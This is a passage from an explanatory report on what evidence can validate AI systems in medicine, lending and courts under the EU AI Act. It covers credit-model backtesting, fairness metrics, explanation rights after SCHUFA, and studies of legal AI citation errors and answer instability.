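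More recent studies have tested AI in clinics. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A tool based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes in the background and warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who later said they were not feeling better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes the model, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

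*An LLM Chatbot to Facilitate Primary-to-Specialist Care Transitions* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in China of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations took 3.1 minutes on average when patients had used the chatbot alone beforehand, compared with 4.4 minutes without it, and patients found it easier to communicate with their doctor. Because patients were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the chatbot shortens consultations. The trial was not designed to show whether patients recovered faster or whether the shorter consultations missed more illnesses.

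### Matching claims to evidence

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The model can answer questions of this type | How it deals with real patients and incomplete information |
| Retrospective test | The system classified past patients from these hospitals with the stated accuracy | Whether it works elsewhere |
| External validation | The accuracy holds at the other hospitals tested | Whether staff learn anything new in time to act |
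| Prospective study | The system works with live data and busy staff | Whether the software caused any improvement |
| Randomised trial | Using the software caused the measured difference | Outcomes nobody measured, other settings and later versions |

A provider still needs the cheaper retrospective studies after a trial. MASAI had fewer than 100 interval cancers in each arm, far too few to compare small subgroups of women, and the average result could be good even if results were poor for some of them. Comparing these subgroups requires large collections of past mammograms. The provider can also use these mammograms to check whether a new version still finds the cancers that the trial version found, since running a five-year trial for every update is impractical.

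Neither the MDR nor the AI Act requires a randomised trial for most diagnostic software, but a notified body can still insist that manufacturers claim only what their studies support. The triage company from the earlier example had tested its tool on old records from a hospital that supplied no training data. It could state that the tool flagged 97% of critically ill patients in those records, but not that patients would see a doctor sooner or that fewer would die. To support those further claims, it could introduce the tool in 20 emergency departments in random order and compare waiting times and deaths before and after each department starts using it, allowing for changes that affect all of them, such as a wave of influenza.

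## What can the evidence show in lending?

A lender that turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so it can count only some of its model's mistakes, whereas a hospital usually finds out eventually whether a patient was ill. Lenders still have decades of experience testing credit models, because mistakes cost them money and banking supervisors require the tests.

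### Which credit systems are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishes their credit score. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), creditworthiness means a person's ability and willingness to meet payment obligations. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The Annex III entry does not cover systems that assess only companies. The table gives some of the draft's examples.

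| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| A score that supports decisions on consumer credit or mortgages | A system that only values the house securing the mortgage |
| A credit agency's score that phone companies or landlords use | Customer groups for marketing, if they play no part in the credit assessment |
| One system that assesses borrowers and also sets their interest rate | A separate system that only sets the rate |
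| Checks for publicly backed student loans | Checks for loans to buy securities |
| | Monitoring of existing loans for the bank's own risk control |

The Commission limits the entry to essential services, a term from the heading above it. Bank accounts, ordinary loans and mortgages count as essential, while premium credit cards and travel loans do not. A provider that relies on this limit must show that its system is only for non-essential services, so a lender with one model for all personal loans cannot use it.

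The exclusion of pricing is harder to defend. A separate pricing system could offer one borrower 6% interest and another 25%, and for many people an offer of 25% amounts to a refusal. Under the Commission's general principle, splitting a task among linked systems does not avoid high-risk status. This might cover some of these cases, but the draft does not explain how the principle fits with the pricing exclusion.

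Annex III itself exempts systems that detect financial fraud, such as forged payslips. According to the European Commission, fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, but the lender may also use the result in its credit assessment. A lender can therefore refuse someone a loan because of a false fraud alarm from a system that never had to meet the Act's accuracy requirements. The exemption does not cover systems against money laundering, but these fall outside the entry anyway unless they also evaluate creditworthiness.

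The Act bans social scoring, but the ban does not cover credit scoring that has a clearly defined purpose and follows the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a credit score could still come under the ban if it relied on unrelated data about someone's social life or led to disproportionate treatment.

Some older models may not count as AI systems under the AI Act. Many lenders use logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted characteristics such as income and past arrears. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system mention it among the established methods that can fall outside the definition. But a formula whose weights come from data on past loans seems to fit the wording of Article 3(1), and a lender would be taking a risk by assuming otherwise.

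### What banks may do under their existing rules

A bank that assesses its own credit model under internal control needs a quality management system under Article 17. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, the bank can meet most of this duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law. It still needs the AI Act's own procedures for risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. It must also take harmonised standards into account, so EN 18286 is relevant to banks too.

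*Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk) contains a similar allowance for banks as deployers, who are treated as meeting their duty to monitor a system in use if they follow their existing governance rules. *Recital 158* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that this is because financial law already regulates how institutions manage risk, including when they use AI. A credit agency that is not a regulated financial institution probably cannot use either allowance. Neither allowance affects the requirements for the model, such as Article 10 on data and Article 15 on accuracy.

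The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that works to make banking supervision consistent, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in a factsheet of 21 November 2025. It found no significant contradictions, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*. Four days later, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance. Both documents called for proportionate rules without unnecessary burdens.

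Banking rules and the AI Act can require different evidence even where they don't contradict each other. Banking rules exist mainly to keep banks solvent, so supervisors worry most about models that underestimate defaults. The AI Act also protects applicants, who are harmed when a model overestimates their chance of defaulting. A bank can therefore satisfy its supervisor that a model doesn't underestimate defaults without having checked whether it overestimates the risk for individual applicants.

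Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) found only a few examples of firms that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) puts the share of EU banks using AI at 92%. That figure covers AI of every kind, so it does not show how many banks use AI to assess borrowers.

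### How lenders validate a credit model

Validators usually begin with ranking, which means checking whether people who defaulted had received worse scores than people who repaid. Banks mostly express this as the Gini coefficient:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

An AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, converts to a Gini of 0, an AUC of 0.75 to a Gini of 0.5, and a perfect AUC of 1 to a Gini of 1. Like the AUC, the Gini doesn't measure whether the predicted default rates are correct. It also depends on who is in the sample. If a lender approves only safe applicants, the same model will have a lower Gini among them than among everyone who applied, because safe applicants are hard to rank against each other.

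Banks test calibration by backtesting, which compares earlier predictions of default with what happened later. They test each risk grade as well as the whole portfolio, because a model that overestimates risk for safe borrowers and underestimates it for risky ones can still predict the right total number of defaults. However, if a bank runs independent tests on 20 grades at the 95% level, a perfectly calibrated model has about a 64% chance of failing at least one, so a single failure is weak evidence of poor calibration.

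Stability checks look for changes in the applicants. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the shares of applicants in each score band at two dates. Suppose 50% had low-risk scores, 30% medium and 20% high when the bank built the model, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. For each band, the bank multiplies the change in the share by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old, then adds up the results:

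−0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.06

By a common rule of thumb, index values below 0.1 are harmless and values above 0.25 require action. The rule has no firm statistical basis. In this example, the index is reassuringly low even though the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half.

For the large banks that it supervises directly, the ECB explains in a guide how it interprets the rules on internal models, which banks use to calculate how much capital they need. In answers to common questions, the ECB (2025) says that it added a section on machine learning in July 2025 because the industry had asked for clarification. The ECB (2026) kept a section on the subject in the current edition. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026) summarises what the ECB expects:

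- The bank can justify the model's complexity, and people who use the model can understand its explanations.
- Validators test the model on borrowers it was not trained on, and on a later period than the training data.
- They check whether results change with the settings or the random elements of training, and the bank records the random seeds and the order of the data so that others can reproduce the model.
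- They review the tools that explain the model at least once a year.

This overlaps considerably with Article 15, and a bank can reuse much of the work. Checking the random elements of training, for instance, also tests for underspecification. But the ECB's guide covers models that the largest banks use to calculate capital, and many smaller banks and most online lenders have no such models. The ECB has also stated that its supervisory expectations are not binding (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026, *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations*).

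A capital model will often not escape the AI Act as a tool for monitoring existing loans. The Commission's example covers only systems intended solely for that purpose, and banking rules require banks to use the ratings from their capital models in credit decisions as well.

### A backtest of 1,000 loans

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 1,000 borrowers will default within a year. The bank expects 20 defaults. If defaults are independent, their number has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. A test at the 95% level that looks only for underestimated risk rejects the model when defaults exceed

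20 + 1.645 × 4.4 ≈ 27

So the bank could see 27 defaults, 35% more than predicted, and still have no statistical reason to reject the model. An exact calculation would also allow 28, since the chance of 28 or more is 5.1% if the model is right. If the true default rate is 3%, 1.5 times the predicted rate, the bank will still see 27 or fewer defaults, and the model will pass the test, about one time in three.

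More loans help if defaults really are independent. With 10,000 loans, the limit is about 223 defaults, only 12% above the expected 200.

Defaults are rarely independent, because many borrowers get into difficulty together when a large employer closes or interest rates jump. The design effect therefore applies to loans in one year, as it did to patients at one hospital. A correlation of just 0.005 between any two borrowers' defaults makes the variance for 1,000 loans about six times as large as it would be if defaults were independent. The limit then rises from 27 defaults to about 38, so nearly twice the predicted number would be compatible with the model.

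Adding loans from the same year barely narrows this wider range. At that correlation, the limit is a default rate of 3.8% for 1,000 loans and still about 3.6% for a million. The bank needs data from more years, but a model that has been in use for ten years has probably changed, and so have the bank's customers.

The usual test also checks only whether the model underestimates risk. If the model predicts a 2% default rate and the true rate is 1%, the test will almost never reject it, though the bank may be refusing or overcharging people who would have repaid. A provider that wants to show accuracy under the AI Act should test for both underestimates and overestimates. With such a test, anything from 12 to 28 defaults among 1,000 independent loans would be compatible with a prediction of 2%.

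Banks calibrate capital models to the average default rate over many years, which is right for calculating capital but can make the predictions wrong for any single year. If the default rate is 1% in four years and 6% in a fifth, the average is 2%, and a model that predicts 2% every year is wrong about borrowers in all five. The provider should state in the instructions for use that the figure is a long-run average, because a loan officer may otherwise take it for a forecast.

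### What the lender never sees

All these tests use only borrowers who received a loan. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the bank rejects the 3,000 with the worst scores, and 2% of the other 7,000 default. The bank can check its predictions for the 7,000. It may believe that 15% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, but the true figure could be 8% or 25%, and the bank couldn't tell from its own records.

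The bank therefore cannot directly calculate how many good borrowers it turned away, which is the error that matters most to applicants. It also cannot calculate sensitivity for all applicants, because it rejected some of the people who would have defaulted. If the declared accuracy is based only on approved loans, it does not cover everyone the system assesses, and the provider should say so in the instructions.

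Lenders use several methods, known as reject inference, to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The simplest is to extend the pattern found among approved borrowers to the rejected ones. This assumes that two people with the same data are equally likely to repay whether or not the bank approved them, which is doubtful when a loan officer rejected one of them after noticing something that is not in the data. Lenders can also ask a credit agency whether rejected applicants repaid a similar loan elsewhere. This uses real outcomes, but only for people whom another lender accepted, perhaps at a different interest rate.

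The most convincing way for a bank to test its model is to approve a random sample of applicants just below its cutoff. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of default for each of 500 such applicants, but only 30 default instead of the expected 50. If defaults are independent, that is about three standard deviations below the expected number, which is good evidence that the model overestimates risk near the cutoff. The bank learns nothing about applicants far below the cutoff. It cannot simply extend the experiment to them, because EU consumer credit law allows a loan only if the borrower is likely to be able to repay, and a default can do the borrower lasting harm.

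Banks also have to wait to learn whether approved loans will be repaid. Banking rules generally treat a borrower as in default after more than 90 days of material arrears, or earlier if repayment looks unlikely. Models usually predict defaults over one year, so a bank that introduces a model in January 2028 will not have a full year's results for its first customers until January 2029. Missed first payments give an earlier warning, but they mostly reveal fraud and severe difficulties. None of these early results will include borrowers who default after losing their jobs in the third year of a mortgage.

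By then a recession may have changed the relation between the data and the risk of default. The population stability index can stay at zero even so, because it tracks only who applies and what scores they get, which may not have changed. A test on a later period would detect the change only if that period includes a recession. Even then, the default figures can mislead. In 2020, for example, governments and banks let many borrowers postpone payments, so defaults stayed low while incomes fell. A model trained on that year's data could learn that a loss of income hardly affects the risk of default.

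A provider can simulate a downturn by raising unemployment or lowering incomes in the test data. The result depends on assumptions about how borrowers would react, so it is better evidence of how fragile the model is than of how many people will default.

### When two measures of fairness conflict

A lender may want to show that its model for flagging applicants who are likely to default treats two groups equally. It seems fair to require that a flag be equally reliable in both groups and that the model miss the same share of future defaulters in each. Suppose the model meets both requirements, so that in each group half of the flagged applicants would default and the model misses 40% of defaulters. The groups differ only in how many people default.

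| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Defaulters flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Defaulters missed | 40 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| Flagged although they would repay | 60 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| False alarms among those who would repay | 60 of 900 (6.7%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

A reliable borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A. The arithmetic forces this result. With a default rate *p*, a share *v* of correct flags and a share *m* of missed defaulters, the false-alarm rate must be

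(*p*/(1 − *p*)) × ((1 − *v*)/*v*) × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false-alarm rates must also differ unless the model makes no false alarms. Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

With a better model for group B, the lender could reduce that group's false-alarm rate to 6.7% while missing the same 40% of defaulters. It would then flag about 53 reliable borrowers along with the 120 defaulters, so 69% of the flags in group B would be correct, compared with 50% in group A. A flagged person in group A would then have reason to complain, because the same flag is weaker evidence against them. The lender could also change the balance by setting a different cutoff for each group, but people with the same predicted risk would then get different decisions because of their group, which may itself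 be unlawful discrimination.

The AI Act does not specify which measure of fairness providers should use, so a provider should choose one before testing, as Article 9(8) requires for metrics in general. In lending, false alarms deserve particular attention because they deny loans to people who would have repaid them. Better data reduce the problem for everyone, since a more accurate model makes fewer errors that could affect some groups more than others.

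The default rates in the table are uncertain, because a real lender knows them only for approved applicants. If it has been stricter with group B, the members of that group who got loans may be unusually likely to repay. A real difference in default rates may also come from lower wages or insecure jobs, partly caused by discrimination elsewhere. The measures in the table cannot distinguish these causes.

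### Sensitive data for testing bias

To fill in such a table, a lender has to know which group each person belongs to. It usually knows its customers' ages and often their sex, but it rarely records ethnicity, religion or health. These are special categories under data protection law, and companies generally may not process them without a specific justification. Removing ethnicity from a model makes any disadvantage to an ethnic group harder to measure but does not prevent it, since an address or a type of job can carry much of the same information.

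The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act. The article lets providers of high-risk systems process these data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The amendment also extended the permission, previously limited to providers of high-risk systems, to deployers and to providers of other AI, so a bank that buys a scoring system can test it on its own customers.

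The conditions protect applicants, but they also make the evidence harder to check. Other parties are not allowed access to the records, so a bank probably cannot give them to an outside auditor, who would have to rely on totals or direct the bank's own staff. Once the records are deleted, nobody can rerun the original test. The bank should therefore keep the code, the totals for each group and a precise description of the sample.

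A bank that is allowed to use the data still has to obtain them. If it asks customers for their ethnicity, those who answer may differ from those who refuse. If it guesses ethnicity from names and addresses, which also counts as processing sensitive data, wrong guesses will hide part of any difference in approval rates. If two groups are the same size, 20% of the guesses are wrong in each, and the mistakes are unrelated to the credit decision, a true gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates will look like a gap of 6.

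### Language models as loan officers

An auditor can stress-test a large language model for bias by changing one detail of a case. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues did this with real US mortgage applications, varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. Models from three leading companies recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was largest for applicants with low credit scores. When the researchers told the model to make unbiased decisions, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank.

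The two versions of each application differ only in the stated race, so this is strong evidence that the stated race influenced the recommendations. But the models are old, and we can't infer much from the result about how large the gap would be in a current one. The large effect of a single instruction is also a little worrying, because another change to the instructions might bring the gap back. A lender would therefore have to repeat the test even after changing only the prompt.

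The analysis of such a test should focus on the pairs in which the two versions received different decisions. Suppose an auditor submits 2,000 pairs, and in 60 of them only one version is approved. If the changed detail had no effect, each version should be the approved one in about 30 of those 60 pairs. If one version is approved in 45 of them, that is almost four standard deviations above the expected number, although the overall approval rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points. The auditor should also submit some identical pairs to measure how often decisions differ at random.

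European lenders would rarely give a model an applicant's ethnicity, so the realistic risk comes from indirect signals. An auditor can test these by changing a name, a birthplace or the fluency of a written explanation. The effect of changing an address is harder to interpret, because an address may be related to both ethnicity and house prices, which can legitimately matter for a mortgage. Testing single details also misses the effect of combinations, so these tests can complement a comparison of actual approvals and defaults across groups but cannot replace it.

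### What lenders must explain after SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

Lenders also owe explanations to individual applicants, mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. For such decisions, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

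In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency would owe people no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it would not know how the score was calculated.

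The judgment does not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, with safeguards such as the right to contest the decision. A lender that claims its staff make the decisions now needs evidence that they do. If loan officers depart from the score in only 2 of 1,000 cases, they are probably drawing strongly on it, even if an officer signs every decision.

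*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. It may be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

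Trade secrets do not remove this right. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right. National law may not impose a general rule excluding access to such information.

Two newer laws add to these rights. Article 86 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision with significant effects, where other EU law does not already provide for this. The explanation can also help applicants when a human made the decision with the help of AI. The Act also requires deployers in lending to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The revised Consumer Credit Directive (EU) 2023/2225 gives consumers a right to human intervention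 and an explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically.

A lender can test its explanations much as it tests its model. Suppose it tells an applicant that she would have received the loan with €200 more income a month. The lender can enter the higher income, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the model approves her. If it does this for 1,000 rejected applicants and the model still refuses 150 of them, 15% of the explanations were false.

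Such errors are likely when a lender uses a separate tool to explain a complex model. These tools are often simplified models, and two of them can give different reasons for the same refusal. The Court requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, so a plausible reason that had no influence on the score would not be enough. Even when the explanation is true, the model may be bad. An applicant may learn that her short employment record counted against her without learning whether people with short records default more often.

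## What can the evidence show in courts and legal decision-support?

Courts learn even less than lenders about whether their decisions were right. A higher court may overturn a judgment, but its ruling is another legal opinion, and most losing parties never appeal. A company that makes software for judges therefore has to decide what counts as a correct answer before it can measure accuracy.

### Which judicial systems are high-risk

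The justice entry in Annex III covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI that does similar work in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, limits the coverage of alternative dispute resolution to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. It also excludes purely administrative tasks that do not affect the outcome of individual cases, and states that a human must make the final decision.

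The table gives draft examples from the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page for providers and deployers.

| High-risk | In scope but exempt | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting judgments or their reasoning | Sorting incoming claims by type of case | Transcribing hearings |
| Drafting decisions on small claims | Searching a public case-law database and summarising the results | Building a timeline of events from the evidence |
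| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of a case | Correcting the style of a judge's draft | Assigning cases by judges' workload |
| Suggesting text based on the outcomes of similar cases | Checking a finished draft for factual points it leaves out | Anonymising judgments |

A legal research tool is high-risk if it analyses the facts of the case, for example by reading the case file and selecting the relevant precedents itself. If a judge types "family maintenance" and gets a list of judgments, the European Commission regards the tool as a search engine rather than a high-risk system.

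Some tools that the Act does not class as high-risk could still mislead a judge. A timeline tool may omit a medical appointment, which could change how a judge understands an injury claim, and a search engine may summarise a judgment wrongly. Neither tool would have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

Software for private lawyers is outside the entry, which covers only tools for judicial authorities, for people acting on their behalf, and for similar use in dispute resolution. None of the Commission's examples deals with lawyers' software. But many legal research products suit lawyers and judges equally well. Under the Commission's general principle on broadly marketed systems, such a product may be high-risk if the company advertises it to "all legal professionals" without consistently excluding courts.

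AI that helps an immigration office or a benefits agency make the original decision comes under other entries in Annex III. The justice entry becomes relevant when the applicant appeals to a court.

### Questions without one right answer

Some legal questions have a definite answer, such as whether a judgment exists or when the deadline for an appeal expired. Others require judgment, such as whether a restriction is "no more extensive than necessary", and two competent lawyers can read the same file and disagree. *Caveat Lector* (2024) asks who would decide which of several defensible answers is best, since human lawyers would give different answers too.

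Article 15 still requires the provider to declare a level of accuracy. The provider can measure accuracy against four main substitutes for an agreed correct answer, but each has a serious flaw.

| Substitute | What it measures | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable citations | Whether the sources exist and support what the tool attributes to them | An answer can cite real sources correctly and still miss the decisive one |
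| Expert grading | Whether lawyers consider the answer good | Graders disagree and may reward thoroughness over judgement |
| Agreement with judges | Whether several judges would decide the same way | Judges can share a mistake |
| Prediction of past outcomes | Whether the answer matches what a court decided | It rewards repeating old errors, and the model may have read the judgment |

### Checking the citations

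Companies that sell legal research tools usually try to prevent invented citations by designing the tools to search a legal database and give the documents they find to a language model. Some advertised the results as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim with more than 200 questions on US law, fixed in advance. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. The three commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The best, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

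The researchers designed the questions to expose weaknesses, so the rates in ordinary legal work may have been lower. The products have also changed since 2024. But the test showed that searching a database cannot prevent every error, because a real source may be the wrong one. In a trial question before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion law that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Checking only that the cited case exists would not have caught this error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that tests should ask whether a source supports the claim in that jurisdiction, on that date and before that court.

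A newer model can produce more false citations than an older one. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests to draft legal documents. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had mismatched names and references. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, if errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one false citation.

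A research tool should also recognise when it has found no suitable source. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with passages from US judgments that cite an earlier case. The models had to choose which of five statements described what the earlier case had decided, or answer that none did. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case. The six language models chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of these altered passages. Most were cheap models, and all ran at low reasoning settings or had none, so stronger models may do better.

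Demir also accepted the best language model's answer only when a second model chose the same one. The second model was of a type that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% of all passages to 9.4%, but people would have had to review 12.7% of passages even though the correct statement was among the options, up from 3.0%. A court might well accept that trade-off, since looking up a case takes minutes and a wrong precedent can decide an appeal.

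Providers can automate part of the checking. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It found 84% of the errors, but judging by the published scores, only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. It caught 53% of wrong page references, and *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) also found that models accept citations that give the right case but the wrong page. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) warns that gaps in a checker's database affect the reported rate of invented citations, because a genuine judgment missing from the database can look invented.

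### Fabricated citations in real cases

These failures reach the courts. In November 2026, the President of the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing anyone before the Court for two years. According to the Court's *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), she had used AI to draft submissions that cited cases that did not exist, paragraphs that did not appear in real judgments, and real judgments that plainly contradicted her argument.

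Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. In a UK immigration case from November 2025, for example, a lawyer cited one invented authority and misrepresented four real ones. The database contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,203 by 19 October 2026, according to Demir. In 933 of the 2,203, someone cited a real source for something it does not support. Some of the cases concern judges' own orders.

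The count does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin's statement that the database does not cover all fake citations. The database tripled in ten months, which could mean that more people used AI, that they checked it less, or that judges became more alert. It does show that these errors occur, so a provider cannot dismiss them as hypothetical when it identifies risks under Article 9.

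### What expert graders can add

Lawyers can judge qualities that a citation check misses, such as whether an answer addresses the question. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a study from July 2025, put 200 questions on US law to four AI products and to lawyers who worked without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, source quality 40%, and clarity 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

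This is decent evidence that the products could match lawyers on ordinary research questions, but the graders compared each answer with a model answer from a law firm. Vals AI suspects that the lawyers lost points because their shorter answers left out parts of the model answer, which a client might not have missed. The AI products had a higher average score than the lawyers but also received more scores of zero. Companies could withdraw their product before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI.

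A provider that uses expert grading should publish how often the graders disagreed. An average of 70% can come from two graders who both found an answer mediocre, or from one who gave it 100% and another who gave it 40%, in which case the average reflects neither grader's opinion.

The two studies used different products, questions and scoring, so they do not show that legal tools improved greatly between 2024 and 2025. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal AI research in general, which consists of a few studies that each test particular tools on a particular task.

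### Comparing models with judges

If no correct answer is beyond dispute, judges' decisions seem the natural standard. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The earlier researchers had varied whether precedent favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, although sympathy should have been legally irrelevant. When precedent favoured the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the judges. Overall, GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent regardless of sympathy, while the judges were influenced by sympathy and gave precedent little weight. The full documents were too long for GPT-4o, so it worked partly from its own summaries.

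In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a more ordinary case. A woman's pain and other non-financial harm from a car accident were valued at $750,000. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions, a fixed rule required the law of the place where the accident happened. In others, a flexible standard required the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers of the experiment took to be the state where both parties lived.

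GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in 200 of 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. But the 200 runs covered eight versions of one dispute, so they count as little more than a single case. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

The answer key is open to doubt. Posner and Saran think the flexible standard may allow more than one outcome, in which case many of the judges' apparent errors were legitimate. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. In one version where the key required Kansas law, 82% chose Nebraska law, which gave the injured woman full damages. GPT-5's answer matched the key in every run of that version, so a provider that treated the majority of judges as correct would have marked it wrong every time.

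Agreement between judges is therefore more useful for identifying which questions can test a tool's accuracy than for establishing the correct answers. If several judges independently reach the same result, a tool's different result needs an explanation. If they split evenly, any accuracy figure for that question means little.

Both experiments used American judges and American materials. The evidence for European law is thinner. Posner and Saran mention a test with almost 5,000 Portuguese legal questions, on which the best models of GPT-4o's generation answered more than 80% correctly. They also mention work on Luxembourg's traffic law and on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. These tests covered tasks such as answering questions and classifying or extracting text. A provider that sells to a Polish or Greek court cannot assume that results from American case law carry over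 to that court's language and legal codes.

### Predicting what courts decided

Past judgments are plentiful, which makes testing easy, but a program's agreement with them can show very little. A program can score well by always choosing the more common outcome, as with overall accuracy in screening. Judges also write up the facts in a published judgment after deciding the case, so those facts may already hint at the outcome.

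Posner and Saran point to two other problems in *Judge AI*. Published judgments are an unrepresentative sample of disputes, because most disputes settle or end without a published opinion. The model may also have read the judgment during training. Demir's results suggest the second problem is real. Given only a case's citation, the strongest models identified what the case had decided about three times in four, while guessing would succeed one time in five.

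In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested three leading models of the time on cases chosen to be hard, 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had disagreed. They used a language model to condense the cases and changed the names. The models chose the winning side in 46% to 54% of their answers, about the rate expected by chance. They agreed with each other much more often, in 70% to 79% of answers. Models may therefore agree because they read a question in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

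### The same appeal, a different winner

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mainly wanted to know whether a model would give the same answer twice. They asked each question 20 times, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable.

| Model | Questions on which the winner changed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) |

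Small computing differences can cause such variation, as with the essays about Feynman, but here they changed who won. A legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments. A judge who sees only one persuasive draft therefore cannot tell whether a second run would have produced an equally persuasive draft for the other side.

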